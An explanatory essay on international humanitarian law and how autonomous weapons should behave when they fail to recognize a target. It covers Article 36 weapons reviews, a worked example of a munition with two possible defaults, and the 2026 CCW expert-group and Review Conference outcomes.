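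Soldiers and armies disagree about which signs mean surrender. The ICRC reports that Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle may also look much like one about to shoulder it. The ICRC concludes that states should ban autonomous weapons that target people. Without a ban, holding fire at an unclear gesture is the sensible default for an uncrewed weapon, because only the weapon would be lost if the soldier were still fighting.

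### An unknown object approaching fast

A ship's crew that fires in self-defence must still verify its target. These rules apply to the crew because Article 49(1) counts violence against an enemy as an attack "whether in offence or in defence".

Time pressure and danger affect what the law requires in case of doubt. A crew with 13 seconds to open fire can do far less to resolve doubt than a staff with a week to study photographs. Under both the US manual and the ICRC's guidance on civilians who take part in hostilities, danger to one's own forces affects how much doubt is acceptable. Nasu and Watts quote the lawyer William Boothby's view that, against a surprise attack, an object's dubious character "may well be sufficient to justify its attack". An object that flies straight at a warship at 300 metres per second and answers no calls could meet that description.

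However, verification begins with planning, so more time is available for it than the 13 seconds. A navy that has had weeks to learn the local airline routes and test its friend-or-foe equipment can't excuse a failure to verify by citing only the last few seconds.

Wood treats missile defences as an easy case, because they target objects that "can, by definition, only be hostile". That is true of missiles, but crews and computers have mistaken friendly aircraft for missiles, including the British Tornado in 2003 and the F/A-18s near the *Gettysburg*. The rule of doubt would not have helped those pilots, because it protects civilians, not friendly combatants. Of the wrongful shootdowns described earlier, the rule is relevant only to those of the two airliners.

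Admiral Crowe thought the captain of the *Vincennes* was entitled to suspect the unidentified aircraft until someone proved otherwise. Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I requires the opposite presumption for the people aboard. In case of doubt, they must be considered civilians. The protocol did not bind the United States, and the captain had less than five minutes, so the article alone doesn't settle whether he acted unlawfully. But a navy that programmed Crowe's reasoning into an automatic gun would be reversing the rule.

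When the gun protects a city, the defender also has duties to the people living there. Article 58 requires each side to protect civilians under its control from the effects of military operations "to the maximum extent feasible". This includes moving people away from military sites, building shelters, sounding alarms and, arguably, running an air defence. The duty is a strong reason to have a weapon that can stop missiles, but the defender still has a duty to verify what the weapon fires at, since an unidentified aircraft could be an airliner carrying civilians.

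A crew in doubt has the most freedom to fire when the target is a small drone with nobody aboard. If the drone turns out to be a hobbyist's, the mistake destroys a civilian object but probably kills no one, so under Schmitt's sliding scale a crew could fire despite considerable doubt. A strict more-likely-than-not standard would forbid firing at a drone that is only 5 per cent likely to be armed, even if firing would reduce expected deaths.

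These provisions prohibit some attacks but never require a crew to fire. Letting a missile through because a gun's software didn't recognize it does not violate the rule of doubt, even if the crew die. States have to choose the default themselves for cases in which firing would be lawful but the target is uncertain.

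## How weapons reviews examine default behaviour

States choose a weapon's default behaviour, but Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also requires them to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". This obligation applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon. The legal examination, called an *Article 36 review*, also takes place in peacetime, so lawyers can ask how a munition will respond to an unfamiliar truck long before it is used.

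### What a review decides

A state may not field a weapon that would be unlawful in all circumstances, but if the weapon would be unlawful only in some, reviewers restrict its use. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) gives the example of an autonomous incendiary weapon, which a reviewer should allow only against structures or unoccupied vehicles because of the rule against unnecessary suffering. The weapon's software then has to determine whether a vehicle is empty, and it needs a default behaviour for when it can't.

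Reviewers check a weapon against every rule of international law that binds their state, including human rights and environmental law. They don't have to consider whether it is effective, ethical or worth its cost. A ship's gun that holds fire at every unidentified object can therefore pass easily, since the rules on targeting never require it to fire, and someone other than the reviewers has to consider the danger to the crew.

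A review covers a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. Without this limit no weapon could pass, because a soldier can aim any rifle at a civilian. But the limit is difficult to apply to autonomous weapons. A reviewer can judge an attack on a known radar because the developers foresaw and tested it, but an unrecognized input is by definition something they did not list, so it might seem to fall outside the expected use.

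It doesn't, because a reviewer can expect unfamiliar vehicles in general without expecting any particular one. If a munition sees *n* vehicles during a flight and a share *u* of them is unfamiliar, the chance that it meets at least one unfamiliar vehicle is

$$1 - (1-u)^n$$

If a munition encounters 200 vehicles on a flight, and on average 1 per cent of vehicles are unfamiliar, the chance that it encounters at least one unfamiliar vehicle is 87 per cent. Most normal flights would therefore include one, so the munition's response to it is part of normal use.

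Reviewers can judge a system's default response to unrecognized inputs without listing every input that might trigger it. Fuze engineers already do this when they show that a warhead stays unarmed unless the fuze senses a real launch. Reviewers also need to know how often the classifier mislabels a vehicle with high confidence, because those errors don't trigger the default response.

### Who holds reviews

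Most states are parties to the protocol, but fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews, according to a 2019 article that Buchan cites. Others may conduct them without disclosing it, though he thinks many parties probably do not meet the obligation.

The United States and Israel hold reviews although neither has joined the protocol. The US does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. The ICRC derives a separate duty to review weapons from the Geneva Conventions, which require states to ensure respect for the law of war. Buchan agrees, but thinks this duty is narrower and could be met just before a weapon enters service. By then it may be too late to make large changes to the weapon's default behaviour. For example, a munition may have no room for the extra fuel it would need to divert to an empty field.

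Buchan's article describes what several governments have published about their reviews:

| Government | Published position |
|---|---|
| United States | Reviews weapons and weapon systems, but not other means or methods of warfare |
| United Kingdom | Reviews equipment it buys even if another state has already done so; reviews again after any change in use or capability |
| Australia | Plans reviews across an autonomous weapon's whole life; can approve a weapon with "employment considerations" |
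| Netherlands and Switzerland | A review of a missile system has to include a targeting sensor that is a critical part of it |

Under the Dutch and Swiss approach, a review of the munition would presumably cover its novelty detector and its default behaviour, since both help determine whether the warhead explodes.

None of the guidance that Buchan quotes covers what a weapon does when it fails to recognize something. He quotes the guidance on other points, so this is weak evidence about the guidance as a whole. States also keep most of their reviews secret. It is therefore not established whether any published guidance covers default behaviour, or whether reviewers examine it without being told to. The Pentagon's senior review comes closer to covering this, but it is separate from the legal review.

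### Who supplies the evidence

Reviewers are usually lawyers, so they depend on engineers, testers and often the manufacturer for evidence. A state that buys a weapon has to do its own review and cannot rely on the seller's opinion that the weapon is lawful. Buchan quotes a warning that manufacturers may make "impressive assertions" about accuracy and legality. The buyer can check some of the claims about default behaviour fairly cheaply by putting an unfamiliar truck under the munition and watching how the munition responds.

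Good test results may not be enough to show that a system is reliable. Buchan argues that if nobody can explain how a system distinguishes soldiers from civilians, its success may be "more luck than judgement". For example, some networks recognized military vehicles partly from the ground around them. Training data may also be incomplete, a system that keeps learning can change after its review, and an enemy can alter a school bus so that software misclassifies it as a military transport.

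Buchan thinks reviewers may have to impose strict conditions on a system unless technical experts can show that it is explainable, predictable and secure. The reviewers could limit it to defensive use, restrict it to stable surroundings, or require direct human control at all times. If these conditions are not enough, they may have to reject it.

A weapon used in stable surroundings relies on its default less often because it meets fewer unfamiliar things. Direct human control works until jamming cuts the link, so the reviewer still has to ask what the weapon does after that. Limiting a system to defence helps least, because the default is hardest to choose for a defensive weapon such as a ship's gun.

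Buchan mainly proposes that reviews should also advise commanders. He imagines an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist of conditions for using it. At a 2023 expert meeting that Buchan cites, some participants wanted users to know the conditions for which reviewers had approved a weapon.

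A checklist suits things a commander can check before launch, such as the weather forecast. It is less useful for an unfamiliar truck, which nobody knows about until the munition is above it. The reviewer can still add the rate of unfamiliar vehicles to the list. If reconnaissance shows that villagers have been converting pickups, the commander can send the munition elsewhere.

### When a changed weapon needs a new review

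Buchan would require a new review after a material change to a weapon, judged case by case. Software that defends a state's own networks would need one if engineers modified it to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks, but a drone made lighter to save fuel would not. He rejects continuous review, which some states and scholars favour.

Applied to the munition, his test might work like this:

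| Change | Material? | Effect on the default |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the best match instead of diverting | Yes | Changes what the munition attacks |
| Flag fewer vehicles as unfamiliar | Probably | Fewer vehicles trigger the default |
| Retrain the classifier | Depends on the results | May weaken detection of unfamiliar vehicles |
| Make the airframe lighter to save fuel | Probably not | Longer flights, so more unfamiliar vehicles |
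| Enemy fields new vehicles | No, the weapon is the same | More unfamiliar vehicles |

Even the lighter airframe matters a little. If it lets the munition fly long enough to see 300 vehicles instead of 200, the chance of meeting an unfamiliar one rises from 87 to 95 per cent. New enemy vehicles expose a bigger gap in weapons reviews, because they can make a tested default unsuitable even when the weapon hasn't changed. Reviewing autonomous weapons throughout their service, as Australia plans to do, could catch this.

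If every update required a new review and engineers updated the classifier weekly, lawyers would face 52 reviews a year for one munition. A state could instead write measurable limits into the original approval. For example, an update might need no new review as long as the detector still flags at least 90 per cent of a secret set of unfamiliar vehicles. Testers would refresh the set whenever the enemy fields something new.

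### One munition, two defaults

Suppose a defence ministry is reviewing a munition that searches a public road for three types of radar vehicle. The manufacturer offers two versions. When the first version flags a vehicle as unfamiliar, it flies to an empty field, disarms its warhead and crashes. The second version ignores the flag and continues to whichever vehicle best matches its library, however poor the match.

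On each of 100 hypothetical flights, the munition meets one unfamiliar vehicle and no familiar radar. Ten of the vehicles are new radars and 90 are harmless. The detector flags 70 per cent of each kind. The munition attacks any vehicle the detector does not flag, because it classifies that vehicle as a known radar.

| Default | Diversions | New radars attacked | Harmless vehicles attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
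| Divert and disarm | 70 | 3 | 27 |
| Continue to the best match | 0 | 10 | 90 |

The cautious default still causes 27 wrongful attacks, all involving vehicles that the detector failed to flag as unfamiliar. The detector would have to flag about 95 per cent of unfamiliar vehicles to bring that number below five. A description of the default alone might not reveal these errors, so a reviewer has to examine the detector and the default together.

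| Question | Evidence | Divert and disarm | Continue to the best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the detector miss an unfamiliar vehicle? | Tests on vehicles the developers never saw, in similar terrain | Determines the number of wrongful attacks | Makes no difference |
| What shows that a flagged vehicle is a military objective? | Sensor tests; how common radars are in the area | Nothing needed, as there is no attack | More than a poor match, such as missile-guidance signals |
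| Where does the munition come down? | Fuel and navigation tests; a survey of the field | In the field, if it turns away in time | On the vehicle |
| Is the warhead safe afterwards? | Fuze test records | Essential, because people may find it | Matters if it fails to explode |
| What if the link is jammed and fuel is low? | Tests that combine both problems | It must already have left for the field | It must not accept worse matches as fuel runs out |

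Once the detector is good enough, the reviewer could approve the version that diverts, with conditions on its use. Commanders might have to launch it only when a recently surveyed field is in range, keep a fixed reserve of fuel for reaching that field, and record where each munition crashed so that someone can collect it. They might also have to keep it away from places where civilians drive many unusual vehicles, since the detector will miss some of them.

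The best-match version should fail the review for use over a public road, because the rule of doubt and the duty to verify targets require more evidence for an attack than a poor match. But it might be lawful in a closed military compound if commanders have verified that every vehicle there is a lawful target. An ambulance could drive in after the first strike, so the reviewer might approve only the opening attack.

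A written restriction can't stop a munition that drifts out of the compound with its link jammed. Buchan quotes the lawyer Marco Sassòli, who writes that a review may call for "construction changes that make certain uses impossible". In this case, the reviewer could require software that switches off the best-match default when the munition is outside the compound.

The version that diverts also spares seven new radars that the other version would have attacked. It should not fail a legal review for that reason, but the air force may decide it wants a different munition.

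### The rules the ICRC wants

Each state conducts its own weapons reviews under existing law. The ICRC wants a treaty with common rules, and it has long asked for weapons that people can supervise and deactivate in time. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording for two of its other demands. The group meets under the CCW, a treaty that already restricts mines.

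The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". Designers would no longer need a default for when a weapon that targets soldiers detects an unclear gesture, but a weapon attacking a radar truck could still encounter a crew trying to surrender. The ICRC would also limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. To explain this limit, it gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while but returns to ordinary service before the strike. Attacking the bus could then be wrong even if the software recognized it perfectly.

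Neither rule covers the unfamiliar truck, because a munition meant only for military radars can still fly over such a truck. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons is more useful here. The ICRC wanted to keep a paragraph in the group's draft that prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its users could not anticipate and limit its effects in an attack, as the law of war requires.

Users can anticipate an effect without anticipating the object that triggers it, so the paragraph need not ban every weapon that can meet something new, though a strict reading might seem to. If the munition diverts, it comes down in the same field whether the truck was a radar or a television van. If it attacks the best match, the effect depends on what the truck was, which nobody knows. The paragraph would therefore favour defaults that have much the same effect for every unfamiliar object.

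### What the expert group agreed and deleted

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked for three years on a draft that its chair revised after each round of talks. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) shows the draft as of December 2025, when it contained a ban on effects that users cannot anticipate and several measures that relate to default behaviour.

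The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, compares the report with the June 2026 draft and finds that many of the draft's safeguards are missing.

| Provision in the drafts | What it could have meant for a default | In the final report? |
|---|---|---|
| No use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Favours diverting over attacking the best match | No |
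| No significant change to mission settings without a person | Stops software from accepting worse matches by itself | No |
| Limit on the number of engagements | Caps the damage from a repeated mistake | No |
| Review of modifications that affect targeting | Covers many retrained classifiers | No |
| Timely deactivation, or a self-destruct or similar mechanism | Limits how long a lost munition stays dangerous | Unclear |

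The deactivation provision in the December draft was weaker than it looked because it joined its two requirements with "and/or". A munition that nobody could switch off would have complied as long as it eventually destroyed or disabled itself.

The June draft also required states to be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how these weapons work. According to 한겨레21, Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "explainability" were unclear. A delegate from the University of Nottingham offered definitions, including one of predictability as being able to reliably anticipate a weapon's behaviour in foreseeable conditions of use. This definition raises the same problem as the "expected use" standard in Article 36. The solution is also the same, because it is foreseeable that a weapon will meet unfamiliar objects.

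Türkiye argued that absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability, only for weapons to be predictable. Pakistan's argument is stronger for default behaviour, because engineers can make the response to a flagged object simple enough to predict, even though nobody can predict every label that a classifier will give.

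Israel objected to the paragraph banning unforeseeable effects. It argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not require that a weapon's effects be foreseen before it is used. It added that unexpected things often happen in battle. The United States called the paragraph redundant because another one already required states to use these weapons lawfully. Austria answered that the paragraph had long been in the text without objection and fully reflected existing law.

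If the US and Austria are both right that the paragraph only restated the law, deleting it changed no state's obligations, but it removed a specific sentence that reviewers could have used to ask about defaults. The final report still has some relevant content. The chair describes a requirement that people can understand the weapons' anticipated effects in different circumstances, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a preparatory meeting in September. A reviewer could reasonably count meeting an unfamiliar truck as one of those circumstances.

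The report's definition of these weapons may also affect reviews. It covers a combination of weapons and other components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target. Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that an earlier draft required the parts to be functionally integrated, which excluded a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording might make such equipment subject to Article 36 review merely because it can contribute to an attack.

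This could matter for fallbacks that use another machine's sensors. If a munition can't identify a truck and requests a camera image from a nearby drone, the two briefly form a combination that no reviewer has examined. Sari warns that under the new definition it may not be possible to determine such combinations in advance.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

The experts' report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argued that the text did not fully reflect the progress in the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Austria largely agreed, and complained that important paragraphs had been deleted at the last minute.

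Russia still saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It told the September meeting that states should decide for themselves how to control these weapons, and that the weapons could make it easier to comply with the law. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it could join the consensus on the understanding that the group's text created no new legal obligations.

The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed treaty negotiations, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that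 supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, and those opposed included the US, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia.

The Swiss president of the conference called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

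A munition whose development begins now may not enter service until after 2028. Buchan notes that some states already review new weapons against likely changes in the law, probably to avoid paying for something that a treaty may soon restrict. He thinks that if a treaty changes a state's obligations, the state must review its weapons again. If its detector works well, a munition that diverts to an empty field has a good chance of passing that second review, even if the ban on unforeseeable effects returns. One that attacks the best match would probably need new software.
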